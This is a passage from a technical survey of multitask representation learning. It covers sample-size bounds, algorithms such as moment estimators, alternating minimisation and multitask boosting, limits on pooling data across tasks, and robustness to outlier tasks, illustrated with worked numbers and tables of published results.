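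The simulations also tested a wrong guess for k. Using five features when the true number was two reduced the benefit slightly, while using two when the true number was five hurt accuracy severely. Sharing still beat separate learning in the same region, but when k is uncertain, it is safer to guess too high than too low. Adding enough noise to flip about a quarter of the labels produced a similar pattern, with smaller differences between the methods.

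### Counting the weights of a network

For networks, Baxter derived a simple version of his a + b/t bound in 1995. If the representation has W_H weights and each task's predictor has W_F, the examples per task are of order

W_F + W_H/t,

multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy. The confidence parameter adds a term proportional to ln(1/δ)/t. The constants hide Baxter's limits on how fast a network's output may change with its input.

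Counting weights gives useless estimates for large networks. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, may have 5.5 million weights. With 30 tasks, the estimate is about 184,000 examples per task, before the accuracy factor. Researchers train such networks successfully on little more than a thousand examples per task, so the number of weights isn't the relevant measure of complexity.

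Baxter tested his formula on the ring of ten pixels described earlier, which has 40 possible inputs and 14 tasks that depend only on how many pixels are lit. For each run he drew t tasks and n inputs per task, both with replacement, with t from 1 to 21 in steps of 4 and n from 1 to 151 in steps of 10. One network computed the shared representation, and a small separate network for each task computed that task's output. Training adjusted the shared weights using the errors on all tasks, and each task's output weights using only the errors on that task.

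Because there were only 40 inputs, he could calculate the true error exactly. In three independent simulations, the number of examples per task needed for good generalisation fell as tasks were added, as the formula predicts. In the single-task example he shows, getting the error below 0.01 took 111 examples. By then a learner has seen about 38 of the 40 inputs on average, which leaves only about two to generalise to.

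The representations also changed with the number of tasks. The representation from the single-task run separated three lit pixels from four but hardly distinguished one from two. Representations from more tasks separated all four cases and varied less with position. Baxter then froze a perfect representation and relearned each of the 14 functions, averaging over 32 random starts. This took far fewer examples than training the whole network. *Learning Internal Representations (PhD Thesis)* (2019), which Baxter posted online long after writing it, adds experiments on symmetric Boolean functions and on small binary networks that he trained by exhaustive search. These results support the shape of the formula, but the problems are too small to test its constants.

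### Measuring the split in deep networks

Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, measured both costs in modern networks. They built on the *intrinsic dimension* of a task, which is the smallest dimension of a random subspace in which training reaches 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. Training begins at the network's starting weights and can change them only within that subspace.

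With several tasks, the network can learn the subspace instead of using a random one. All tasks share k directions in the space of weights, and l trainable numbers determine each direction. A task then needs only k coefficients to specify its own network, so the number of parameters per task is

lk/t + k.

This has the form of the linear estimate dk/t + k, with l in place of the input dimension, but k now counts directions among the weights rather than input features. Zakerinia and colleagues call the smallest value that reaches the 90% target the *amortized intrinsic dimension*. The table splits it into shared and task-specific parts. It also lists their upper bounds on the true error for separate and for shared learning.

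| Tasks and network | t | n | Intrinsic dimension, alone | Shared part, lk/t | Own part, k | Error bound, alone | Error bound, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with shuffled pixels, convolutional | 30 | 2,000 | 400 | 21.7 | 10 | 0.612 | 0.196 |
| Digits with permuted labels, convolutional | 30 | 2,000 | 300 | 116.7 | 50 | 0.576 | 0.350 |
| Income from census data, fully connected | 60 | 900 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.566 | 0.388 |
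| Sentiment of product reviews, fully connected | 60 | 2,000 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.332 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes per task, convolutional | 100 | 453 | 200 | 2 | 10 | 0.874 | 0.527 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes per task, transformer | 30 | 1,248 | 200 | 16.7 | 10 | 0.660 | 0.280 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes per task, convolutional | 100 | 450 | 1,500 | 16 | 20 | 0.994 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes per task, transformer | 30 | 1,250 | 550 | 70 | 30 | 0.905 | 0.658 |

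Sharing reduced the parameters per task in every case, by a factor of 1.8 to 42. The reduction was smallest for the digits with permuted labels, where each task assigns labels to digits in its own random way. In separate experiments on both digit problems, with 600 examples per task, the number of parameters per task kept falling as the number of tasks increased from 10 to 100.

Parameters are not yet examples. To get from one to the other, Zakerinia and colleagues rounded the trained parameters to a few values and counted the bits needed to store them. This is the bit count for finite classes again, except that it uses the length of the description of the network actually learned instead of the size of a class. With probability at least 1 − δ,

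true error ≤ training error + √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2nt)),

where b is the number of bits for the shared part and all the tasks together.

For the digits with shuffled pixels, the shared part took 2,323 bits and the thirty tasks took another 508, or about 17 each. A network for one task alone took 855 bits. With 60,000 examples in all, the square-root term in the bound is about 0.128, and adding the training error of 0.101 gives a bound of 0.23. If many more tasks could use the same shared part at 17 bits each, the square-root term would fall toward about 0.054. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the task-specific bits (4,144) exceed the shared bits (2,358), so adding tasks would help less.

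The table uses a sharper version of this bound, which falls as 1/(nt) instead of 1/√(nt) when the training error is zero. In four of the eight rows, the bound for separate learning is higher than the error of random guessing. With sharing, the bound is lower than that error in all eight rows, though only slightly for the convolutional network on CIFAR-100.

Zakerinia and colleagues then reused the learned directions for new tasks, adding some random directions in case the learned ones were not enough. The shared part no longer counts towards a new task's bits, because it was learned without that task's data. The error bound fell from 0.604 to 0.151 for the shuffled digits, and from 0.911 to 0.606 for CIFAR-100 with the transformer.

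These measurements depend on one way of sharing parameters, so the true complexity could be lower. The fixed cost also leaves out the examples used to pretrain the transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It would probably be higher for a service that trains its own extractor from scratch.

### Unequal samples and the limits of sharing

When tasks have different numbers of examples n_j, the standard bound on the average error over tasks replaces n with the harmonic mean of the n_j. If half the tasks have 100 examples and half have 10,000, the harmonic mean is 198, while the ordinary mean is 5,050, so the bound depends mostly on the small tasks. If the average instead weights each task by its number of examples, the bound depends on the total number of examples.

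*Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025) proved sharper bounds for both kinds of average. The usual proof for equal sample sizes would give a rate that depends on the smallest sample, so the paper bounds each task's deviation separately and then combines the bounds. The complexity again has one shared part and one part per task. The shared part measures how far the learned shared distribution over predictors is from one fixed in advance, and each task's part measures how far that task's learned distribution is from the shared one.

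On unequal CIFAR-10 tasks with the same transformer, the bound on the average over tasks fell from 0.307 to 0.270. The version based on the smallest sample gave 0.347. On CIFAR-100 the bound fell only from 0.595 to 0.591, because these sharper bounds help mainly when the training error is small.

The size of the predictors can also matter in practice. Fukuchi and colleagues found that adding a norm penalty to standard metalearning methods made learning new tasks more sample-efficient on several data sets.

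Sharing can reduce a network's error and still do worse than a different method that shares nothing. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* compared shared and separate networks for predicting whole probability distributions, with 100 tasks of 400 examples each. Sharing reduced the error by 8%, 39%, 43% and 53% on four families of artificial tasks, with larger gains on the more complex families. On the fourth family, the shared network had an error of 0.070, while a classical method that averages nearby examples and shares nothing between tasks had an error of 0.064.

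## Choosing an algorithm that comes near the bound

Most of the sample sizes so far apply to a learner that finds the representation and predictors with the lowest training error. Finding them can be harder than collecting the data. For halfspaces with imperfect labels, minimising the number of training mistakes is NP-hard even for a single task, so no known fast algorithm does it for all data. Practical algorithms solve an easier problem, and some need more examples to reach the same error. The number of examples a service needs to learn the shared representation therefore depends on its algorithm.

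Theorists understand linear regression best. As before, the label in task j is c_j·x plus noise, and each c_j combines the k rows of a shared matrix B with the task's own weights a_j. The training error is

Σ_j Σ_i (y_ji − a_j·Bx_ji)²,

where i runs over the n examples of task j. If B is known, finding the weights is ordinary least squares, and the same is true of finding B when the weights are known. With both unknown, the problem is a matrix factorisation and is no longer convex. For example, reversing the sign of every entry of B and every weight leaves all predictions unchanged, so both solutions fit equally well. The point halfway between them is all zeros and predicts zero for every input. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest, may stop at a poor solution on such a problem.

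Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues (2021) note in *Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization* that the general problem is NP-hard, because it includes filling in the missing entries of a low-rank table. If every input has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each example reveals one entry of one task's vector. The methods below avoid such cases by assuming that the inputs vary in all directions.

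### Moment estimators

The simplest methods compute averages from the data and read the subspace off them. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan proposed the following:

1. For each example, multiply the outer product xxᵀ by the squared label y².
2. Average the resulting matrices over all nt examples.
3. Use a singular value decomposition to find the k leading directions of the average.

For Gaussian inputs with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the average approaches 2Σ plus a multiple of the identity matrix, where Σ is the average outer product of the task vectors. The identity matrix adds the same amount in every direction, so the average's leading directions are those of the shared subspace. One example per task is enough, because squaring a label removes its sign. The method needs numerical labels, since the square of a +1 or −1 label is always 1.

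Its squared error is of order dk²/(nt) for balanced tasks, which is k times the lower bound of dk/(nt). The estimator of Niu and colleagues, which multiplies two independent estimates from each task, removes this extra factor of k once n is above k. Each estimate is an average of y·x over half of the task's examples, and the averaging reduces the noise before the multiplication. The learner sums the products over tasks and takes the leading singular vectors. Fast computation then requires no additional data, apart from logarithmic factors. Users can also keep their raw data, because the service needs only the two averages from each user.

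For Gaussian inputs, the average of y·x points along c_j, because the part of x perpendicular to c_j is independent of the label and averages to zero. This also works when the label depends on c_j·x through a curve, such as the logistic curve for yes-or-no labels. Cai and colleagues show that the learner doesn't need to know the curve, which may differ between tasks.

The method can fail when input distributions differ between tasks. Suppose two tasks have the same vector (1, 1), but the second input coordinate has variance 1 in one task and 4 in the other. The averages then approach (1, 1) and (1, 4). The single direction that best fits both averages is about 28 degrees from the true one, and more data does not correct this error. Cai and colleagues warn that a subspace learned this way can lack directions needed for a new task.

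If every task has at least d examples, the whitened least-squares method of Cai and colleagues avoids this problem. It reaches dk/(nt) for balanced tasks and recovers the span of the task vectors even when the tasks have different input distributions.

Moment estimators also have error when the labels are noiseless, because the averages they use fluctuate with the random inputs. With d = 1000, k = 10 and a million noiseless examples, the bound for the y² method still allows a squared error of about 0.1, although there are far more examples than parameters.

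### Alternating minimisation

Thekumparampil and colleagues remove this remaining error by fitting the labels directly. Their method splits the joint problem into two least-squares problems and alternates between them:

1. Start from the matrix B that a moment estimator gives.
2. Keep B fixed and fit the k weights of each task to its own examples.
3. Keep the weights fixed and fit B to all nt examples.
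4. Replace the rows of B with perpendicular rows of length 1 that span the same subspace, and return to step 2.

With noiseless labels and enough data, the error at least halves in every round. When the labels are noisy, the number of rounds needed grows only as the logarithm of nt/(dk²). For d = 1000, k = 10 and ten million examples, the theorem requires about seven rounds.

The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a fairly accurate starting point. For balanced tasks with noise of variance 1, each task needs on the order of k²·log t examples, or about 700 for k = 10 and 1,000 tasks. With very little noise, the requirement falls to k² + k·log t, or about 170. The logarithm appears because, among many tasks, a few will by chance have samples that determine their weights poorly. A variant of the method leaves these tasks out when it updates B, which removes the dependence on t if the noise is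 low enough.

Finding the starting point can take more examples than the rest of the algorithm. The alternating rounds need order dk² examples in total, but the moment estimator that Thekumparampil and colleagues suggest for the start needs order dk³ at this noise level. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, that is a million examples instead of 100,000. The bound of Niu and colleagues implies that their newer estimator would be accurate enough with order dk² examples when n is above k, so it is the better choice for the start.

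### Two-phase gradient descent

In practice, most people train a shared representation by gradient descent on all parameters at once. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan analysed a version of this, but their guarantee needs n of order k⁴, or 10,000 examples per task at k = 10, and stops improving with more tasks once t exceeds d. Ding, Du and Fang (2026), in *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning*, proved a stronger result for a method with two phases:

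1. Start with very small random values for B and the weights, and run gradient descent on the training error. This brings both close to a best solution.
2. Continue with gradient descent, but add a penalty for any difference in scale between B and the matrix of task weights.

The penalty discourages imbalance between B and the weights. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing all the weights by 10 changes no prediction, but it makes the gradients so uneven that a step size suited to B is wrong for the weights. Every solution has a balanced version with the same predictions, so the penalty doesn't exclude any predictions. If the tasks use all k directions about equally, the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem, and no step requires a matrix decomposition.

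The average squared error on the training tasks is of order dk/(nt) when t is below d, and k/n, the marginal cost, when t is larger. In simulations, the method reached a lower error than three other gradient methods. The simulations did not include spectral estimators or alternating minimisation.

The guarantee requires that, for every task and every vector v in d dimensions, the average of (x·v)² over the task's n inputs lie between (1 − r)|v|² and (1 + r)|v|², for some r below 1. This is a strong condition. It fails when n is less than d, because some nonzero v is then perpendicular to all n inputs and the average is zero. "Restricted isometry" conditions in other fields allow fewer examples because they apply only to special vectors, such as those with few nonzero entries. The paper's calculation for Gaussian inputs confirms that its condition covers every vector. The first phase needs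 r to be about 1/√k, which takes on the order of dk examples per task.

With d = 1000 and k = 10, that is 10,000 examples from every task, enough to learn each task alone with a squared error of about 0.1. Pooling 100 such tasks would reduce the error to about 0.01. But the theorem doesn't cover tasks with 20 or 200 examples, which have the most to gain from sharing. The requirement also rises steeply when some directions are weaker than others. If the largest eigenvalue of Σ is four times the smallest nonzero one, the printed condition implies about 4 million examples per task, before constants.

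### What a factor of k costs

Ding and colleagues list a rate of dk²/(nt) for the y² method, alternating minimisation and exact joint least squares, and dk/(nt) for their own method and that of Niu and colleagues. At k = 10, the slower rate, dk²/(nt), requires ten times as much pooled data. With d = 1000, reducing the representation's share of the squared error to 0.05 would take 200,000 examples at the faster rate and two million at the slower one. Learning t tasks separately takes of order td examples, so sharing at the slower rate needs fewer examples only when t is above k², or 100 tasks. At the faster rate, about k tasks are enough when n is above k.

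However, the bounds in the list use two different measures of error. Thekumparampil and colleagues bound the average squared error over the k directions of the subspace by dk/(nt). If all the error falls in one direction, the error there is k times the average, which gives dk²/(nt) for a new task that depends on that direction. The bounds for the two-phase method have the same two rates, dk/(nt) on average over the training tasks and dk²/(nt) for an arbitrary new task. For balanced tasks, the two-phase method therefore has no proven advantage in accuracy over alternating minimisation.

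The table compares the methods when the tasks are balanced and the noise has variance 1. It omits constants and the logarithms in the errors. The third column is for d = 1000, k = 10 and t = 1000.

| Method | Examples per task, n | In the example | Squared error, average direction | Squared error, worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment estimator with y² | 1 | 1 | dk²/(nt) | dk²/(nt) |
| Products of two averages (Niu and colleagues) | 2 | 2 | (dk/(nt))·(1 + k/n) | (dk/(nt))·(1 + k/n) |
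| Whitened least squares (Cai and colleagues) | d | 1,000 | dk/(nt) | dk/(nt) |
| Alternating minimisation (Thekumparampil and colleagues) | k²·log t | 700 | dk/(nt) | dk²/(nt) |
| Two-phase gradient descent (Ding and colleagues) | dk | 10,000 | dk/(nt) | dk²/(nt) |

The entries in the last two columns are upper bounds, so a method with the extra factor k may do better than its bound in practice.

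### Boosting for classification with shared attributes

Bairaktari and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for a case of classification with arbitrary input distributions, which none of the methods above covers. As in their parity example, only k of the d attributes, now coded as +1 or −1, matter to any task. Each task is a halfspace with weight vector θ and margin γ, meaning that |θ·x| is at least γ times the length of θ for every input that occurs. If the weights are integers between −w and w, with an offset of 1/2 to avoid ties, the margin is about 1/(2w√k).

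Trying every set of ten attributes out of 1,000 would mean checking about 10²³ sets. The algorithm instead picks one attribute at a time, using a multitask version of the boosting method AdaBoost. Boosting combines many weak rules, each only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate classifier. Every task starts with a score of zero for all inputs, and each round has three steps:

1. Give each example a weight that is large if its task's current score gets the label wrong or only barely right.
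2. For each attribute and each task, compute the weighted correlation between the attribute and the labels. Square the correlations, add them up over tasks in proportion to each task's total weight, and choose the attribute with the highest sum.
3. Let every task add the chosen attribute to its score, with its own coefficient.

An attribute may count in favour of a label in one task and against it in another. Squaring the correlations prevents them from cancelling out across tasks, and the separate coefficients allow the attribute to have a different weight in each task.

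A useful attribute always exists. For a single task, the margin guarantees that one of the k relevant attributes has a correlation of at least γ/√k with the label, however the examples are weighted. The best attribute may differ between tasks, but with only k candidates, at least one has an average squared correlation of at least γ²/k² across tasks. Bairaktari and colleagues show that each round multiplies an upper bound on the training error by at most 1 − γ²/(2k²), so about (2k²/γ²)·ln(1/ε) rounds bring the average training error below ε.

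The sample sizes are, up to constants,

n ≈ k²·log²(1/ε)/(γ²ε) per task, and

nt ≈ (k²·log d·log(1/ε)/γ² + log(1/δ))/ε in total.

The total number of samples must be enough to identify the attributes, and it grows with log d. The number per task does not depend on d if there are at least about log d tasks.

Joint boosting saves less than it appears to, because its marginal cost contains k². When boosting runs on a single task, there is always an attribute with squared correlation γ²/k, so it needs k times fewer rounds than joint boosting. The same generalisation bound then gives about k·log(1/ε)·log(d/ε)/(γ²ε) examples for that task. By these bounds, joint boosting needs fewer examples per task only when d is above (1/ε)^(k−1). For ε = 0.1, that is 100 attributes if k = 3 but a billion if k = 10. Joint boosting may still do well with far fewer attributes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee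 an advantage in that case.

### A class that is easy alone and hard together

Halfspaces with a margin are easy to learn both alone and jointly. Bairaktari and colleagues also constructed a class that a fast algorithm can learn from one task with many examples, but not from many tasks with a few examples each. The construction starts from a problem in which fast algorithms seem to need far more data than slow ones. For parities of ten attributes out of a million, exhaustive search needs only about 200 examples, while the best known fast algorithm needs around 250,000. The separation assumes that this gap, or a similar one for some other class, is real, which nobody has proved.

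The new class adds a few attributes that turn a small fraction ε of the examples into hints. A hint's label is one bit of an encoded list of the relevant attributes. The encoding splits the list into n + 1 shares, which together are enough to reconstruct it, while n or fewer reveal nothing about it. A learner with enough examples from a single task collects every share and quickly reconstructs the list. In the multitask version, each task has only n examples and its own random encoding. The hints don't help the learner there, because it never gets all the shares for any one task and can't combine shares from different tasks.

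The proof turns any fast multitask learner into a fast parity learner. It divides ordinary parity examples among t artificial tasks, adds fake hints and runs the multitask learner. With at most n shares per task, the fake hints are indistinguishable from real ones. A majority vote over the resulting classifiers then predicts the parity from fewer examples than the assumption allows.

The printed theorem compares algorithms at different levels of accuracy, showing that exhaustive search reaches an average error of 2ε while fast algorithms fail to reach ε/32. No algorithm, fast or slow, could reach ε/32 with so few examples, because it would have to predict the labels of hints it has not seen. The separation still holds when ε is about 0.01 or less, because the same argument then also rules out a fast algorithm with an error of 2ε.

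The result holds for one particular distribution of the added attributes, and Bairaktari and colleagues leave a distribution-free separation as an open problem. The efficient methods of 2026 do not contradict the result, because they rely on the labels' correlation with a linear score. When attributes are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, a parity of two or more of them is uncorrelated with any single attribute, so averages of y·x approach zero and boosting has no correlation to amplify.

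### Matching the method to the data

Suppose 10,000 users each rate 20 photographs numerically, with d = 1000 and k = 10. The estimator of Niu and colleagues suits these data if users' photographs have similar distributions. Its bound on the squared error of the representation is about 0.075, compared with 0.5 for the y² method. The other three methods need more than 20 examples per task. If each user rated several hundred photographs and the ratings contained little noise, a few rounds of alternating minimisation would be worth adding.

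For fifty hospitals with 5,000 records each, whitened least squares is the safer choice, because every hospital has more than d examples and patients probably differ between hospitals. Its squared error for the representation is about 0.04, while a hospital that learns alone has an error of about 0.2. Two-phase gradient descent has proven accuracy only above roughly 10,000 records per hospital. It is most attractive when matrix decompositions are too slow, or when the linear model is part of a larger system that already trains by gradient descent.

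For yes-or-no labels, the choice of algorithm depends on the inputs. If they are roughly Gaussian and the labels are noisy, averages of y·x work with very few examples per task. If the inputs are lists of attributes, only a few of which matter, and the labels follow a clear linear rule, simultaneous boosting is the natural choice. If the labels depend on combinations of attributes that are uninformative on their own, exhaustive search is feasible for two or three relevant attributes. With ten relevant attributes, a service needs much more data or a better description of its inputs.

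## Testing whether the tasks share enough for pooling to pay

The algorithms above assume that the tasks share k features. If they don't, the agnostic bound of Aliakbarpour and colleagues still holds, but only relative to the best classifiers that share a representation. No learner that shares a representation can have a lower average error than those classifiers, however much data it has.

### A case where separate learning overtakes

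Suppose a service has 1,000 users, and each photograph is described by d = 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers. A halfspace through the origin labels each user's photographs without noise. Its weight vector is u for 900 users and v, perpendicular to u, for the other 100. The service wrongly assumes that all users share a single feature, so it sets k = 1.

If the feature's direction makes an angle of θ degrees with a user's weight vector, the best classifier on that feature has an error of θ/180. Turning the direction from u towards v by θ gives an average error of

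0.9·θ/180 + 0.1·(90 − θ)/180,

which is smallest at θ = 0, where it equals 0.05. The best single feature is therefore perfect for 900 users and no better than a coin toss for the other 100.

Separate learning has no such floor. Its error is about 0.5·d/n for Gaussian inputs, by the formula of Aubin and colleagues. The table omits the shared model's estimation error, which is small because data from so many users help to determine one direction.

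| Examples per user, n | Separate learning | One shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20,000 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Separate learning becomes more accurate overall than pooling at about 10,000 examples per user. A second shared feature would remove pooling's error floor and require few additional examples. Even with one shared feature, the 900 users have no reason to switch to separate learning, because the error floor affects only the other 100.

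The worst-case bounds predict the crossover poorly, so a service has to find it by experiment. If we ignore constants and use the agnostic rates for both methods, the bounds put the crossover in this example at about 358,000 examples per user.

### Tasks that share a classifier but differ in how informative they are

Data from one task can be of little use for another even when the same rule is correct for both. Suppose all users agree on which photographs are too blurred to keep, but some have almost no borderline cases. Labels from those users give little information about where the boundary lies.

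Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) studied this situation in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*. As in multi-distribution learning, one classifier is best for every task, but the aim is low error on a single target task. The learner has n examples from each of t source tasks and m from the target, where m may be zero.

A source has *transfer exponent* ρ if every classifier in the class satisfies

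excess error on the target ≤ C·(excess error on the source)^(1/ρ),

for a constant C. With ρ = 1, a source example is worth as much as a target example, up to a constant. With ρ = 2, an excess error of 0.01 on the source guarantees only about 0.1 on the target, and 10,000 source examples are worth about 100 target examples. With ρ = ∞, the source guarantees nothing.

For example, the classifiers could be thresholds on a line, with the true threshold at zero. Target inputs are spread evenly, while the density of source inputs just above zero is proportional to x^(ρ−1). A threshold that is too high by a small amount z has an error proportional to z on the target but only z^ρ on the source. The exponent for transfer from target to source is 1, so target data help with the source task more than source data help with the target task.

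Label noise also matters, and the theorem describes it with a number β between 0 and 1 such that any classifier disagrees with the best one on a fraction of the inputs that is at most a constant times (its excess error)^β. Noiseless labels have β = 1, and β = 0 imposes no restriction. With m examples from the target alone, the best achievable excess error is of order m^(−1/(2−β)).

Now suppose that somebody tells the learner how the sources rank by transfer exponent, but not the exponents themselves. For each r, the learner pools the r best-ranked data sets and keeps every classifier whose training error is statistically compatible with the lowest. It then returns a classifier that survives for every r. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that this matches the best possible rate, up to logarithms, which is the smallest value over r of

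(nr)^(−1/((2−β)·ρ̄)),

where ρ̄ is the average exponent of the r data sets. Take β = 0.5, n = 100, ten sources with ρ = 1 and 990 with ρ = 2. Ignoring constants, the ten good sources give an error of 0.010, while the rate for all thousand is 0.021. The best choice leaves out 990 data sets, although all of them have the same best classifier as the target.

A learner without the ranking can't always find that choice. The theorem covers any β below 1 and any n below 2/β − 1. If t is large enough, every learner without the ranking has an excess error of at least order m^(−1/(2−β)) on some collection of tasks, which is no better than using the target data alone. A learner with the ranking can reach any desired accuracy on the same collection.

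The proof uses one critical input whose label the learner must determine. Good sources contain only this input, always with its correct label. Bad sources rarely produce it, and when they do, the label is correct only slightly more than half the time. But among an enormous number of bad sources, many will by chance produce n samples that are all the critical input with the wrong label. These sources look exactly like good sources would if the wrong label were correct, and there are enough of them that the learner can't identify the good ones.

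When β = 1, the difficulty disappears, and simply pooling all the data is nearly optimal.

### More examples per task do not remove the limit

The condition n < 2/β − 1 is severe. At β = 0.5 it allows at most two examples per task, so one might hope that larger samples would let the learner recognise the good sources. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, proved that this hope fails in general. Their theorem holds for every β strictly between 0 and 1 and every n, provided that

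t ≥ n^(nβ/(1−β)).

There are √(t·n^(nβ/(2−β))) good sources, which have the same distribution as the target, and there are no separate target data. A learner without the ranking has an excess error of at least order (n√t)^(−1/(2−β)), while one that knows which sources are good does better by a factor that grows without limit. Both kinds of source are now very noisy and differ only slightly, so even a large sample from one source is not enough to tell which kind it is.

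At β = 0.5 and n = 10, the required number of tasks is ten billion, of which about 4.6 million are good. At n = 20, it is about 10²⁶. When t grows only as a power of log n, pooling is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Hanneke and Xu leave open what happens between these extremes.

Pooling everything is also nearly the best a learner without the ranking can do in their construction, but this isn't true in general. In another of their examples, one source has informative labels and all the others have coin-toss labels. The error from pooling then does not shrink as n grows, whereas an algorithm that keeps only classifiers compatible with each data set separately has an error of order 1/n.

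Neither theorem contradicts the bounds for shared representations, which both papers place outside their scope. Those bounds control the *average* error over tasks. In the construction of Hanneke and Xu, a wrong label for the critical input adds very little error on the bad sources, which make up nearly all of the tasks. The average error can therefore be tiny while the error on the target is large. The guarantees for individual tasks in linear regression require further assumptions, such as task diversity.

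The pooled sample may not show which tasks are useful for a given target. Domain knowledge can partly rank the tasks by relevance, for instance by placing recent data above old data. Otherwise the evidence has to come from labels in the target task.

### Similar but not identical representations

Often the tasks share their features only approximately. Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, gave each regression task its own k-dimensional subspace and let η be the sine of the largest angle between any of these subspaces and a central one. For balanced tasks with weight vectors of length about 1 and noise of constant variance, the best achievable squared error is of order

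dk/(nt) + k/n + η², or d/n if that is smaller,

up to logarithms. The proof of the matching upper bound needs the tasks' deviations from the central subspace to be spread fairly evenly over directions.

Neither n nor t reduces the η² term, so it is again a floor. The second option, d/n, is the error of separate learning. For d = 1000, k = 10, t = 1,000 and η = 0.1, sharing has a squared error of about 0.012 at n = 10,000, compared with 0.1 for separate learning. The two errors are equal at about 98,000 examples per task, or at about 11,000 if η = 0.3.

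A learner does not need to know η to get the smaller of the two errors. After estimating a vector ĉ from the shared subspace, it chooses the final vector c for each task by minimising

(1/2n) Σ_i (y_i − c·x_i)² + (γ/√n)·|c − ĉ|,

with γ of order √(d + log t). This step is called *biased regularisation*. The penalty grows with the distance from ĉ and not with its square, so the gradient of the training error at the solution has length at most γ/√n. If the gradient at ĉ is already that short, the solution is ĉ itself. Otherwise the solution moves towards the separate estimate. In both cases it ends up within order √(d/n) of the separate estimate, up to a logarithm, which is no more than that estimate's own typical error.

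*Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) uses the same principle for other kinds of structure, such as clusters of tasks. Each task keeps its own estimate, and a penalty pulls it towards a shared prototype. When the assumed structure is wrong, small penalties keep each estimate close to the one its own data would give.

In simulations by Tian and colleagues with 50 tasks, exact sharing did better than separate learning when the subspaces were close and worse when they were far apart. Methods with a correction step also did better when the subspaces were close, and they roughly matched separate learning when the subspaces were far apart. The gain also depended on the length of a task's weight vector, because errors in the shared subspace affect a task in proportion to that length. Tasks with weak signals, and so short weight vectors, therefore have more to gain from sharing.

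### What robustness costs in samples

The guarantee of doing no worse than separate learning requires n to be at least of order d + log t, so a user with 20 photographs and d = 1000 can't have it. Without this guarantee, one of Tian and colleagues' methods needs only order k + log t examples per task, but dissimilar tasks can then make the result worse than separate learning. For logistic labels, the same method needs about k·(d + log t) examples per task, or roughly 10,000 for k = 10 and d = 1000.

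A few tasks may also be complete outliers, because of corrupted labels or a faulty sensor. Let ω be their share. Tian and colleagues limit the damage in two ways:

- The penalised method fits all tasks jointly and penalises the distance between each task's subspace and the central one. Outliers add about ω²k³d/n to the squared error.
- The spectral method fits each task alone, shortens the longest weight vectors and takes the k leading directions. Outliers add about ωk, which doesn't shrink with n.

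Ignoring constant factors, with k = 5 and 2% outliers, the first addition is 5% of the error of separate learning and the second is fixed at 0.1. The theorems also require the outlier fraction ω to be well below k^(−3/2) and 1/k respectively, or 3% and 10% for k = 10. In the simulations with 100 tasks, 2% outliers were enough to make every other multitask method no better than separate learning on the ordinary tasks.

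*Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) presents a method that tolerates far more outliers. The method also starts from separate estimates, but it keeps every direction whose singular value exceeds a noise threshold. Because it doesn't try to exclude the outliers' directions, it doesn't need to know k or ω. The outliers can add unnecessary features, but they can't displace the ones the ordinary tasks need.

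The extra features raise the marginal cost. In place of k, each task pays for up to

k* = min{k + k_out, k + ωt, d, t}

features, where k_out is the number of directions the outliers span. The fixed cost rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ω), because only ordinary tasks help to find the right subspace. With k = 10 and 20% outliers among 1,000 tasks, the fixed cost rises by a quarter. The marginal cost doubles if the outliers share ten directions, but it can rise 21-fold if they are all unrelated.

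In simulations with t = 100, d = 80, n = 150 and ten directions each for ordinary and outlier tasks, the method beat separate learning on the ordinary tasks at every outlier share from zero to 80%. This is the favourable case because the outliers had low rank. For real data, Huang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by cross-validation.

### A test on held-out data

A service can test for sharing before it commits to a design:

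1. Split every task's data into training, tuning and test examples. If new tasks matter, set aside some whole tasks too.
2. Train three models on the same training examples: separate classifiers, classifiers on a shared representation, and one classifier for the pooled data of all tasks.
3. Repeat with different numbers of tasks t at fixed n, and then with different n at fixed t. Add tasks in random order, and always measure the error on the same core group of tasks.
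4. Repeat for several values of k.

The average error over tasks is much easier to measure precisely than the error on one task. If each task has a true error of 10% and 100 test examples, the standard error is 3 percentage points for a single task and 0.3 for the average of 100 tasks.

The same applies to choosing a model. If we pick the best of the three models using 10,000 tuning examples from 100 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that its average error is at most about 3 percentage points above the lowest of the three. If we pick a model separately for each task using only that task's 100 examples, the limit is 31 points. Small tasks should therefore use the model chosen on the pooled examples, while large tasks have enough data to test whether a separate choice works better.

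Tian and colleagues made part of this comparison on smartphone sensor data from 30 volunteers. The task for each volunteer was to distinguish walking and standing from sitting and lying, using 561 variables. They trained on half of each volunteer's 281 to 409 observations. The table shows test errors in percent, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Features k | Separate | Pooled | Exactly shared | Similar subspaces, penalised | Similar subspaces, spectral |
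|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.66 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 1.79 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| 15 | 1.66 | 1.79 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.50 |

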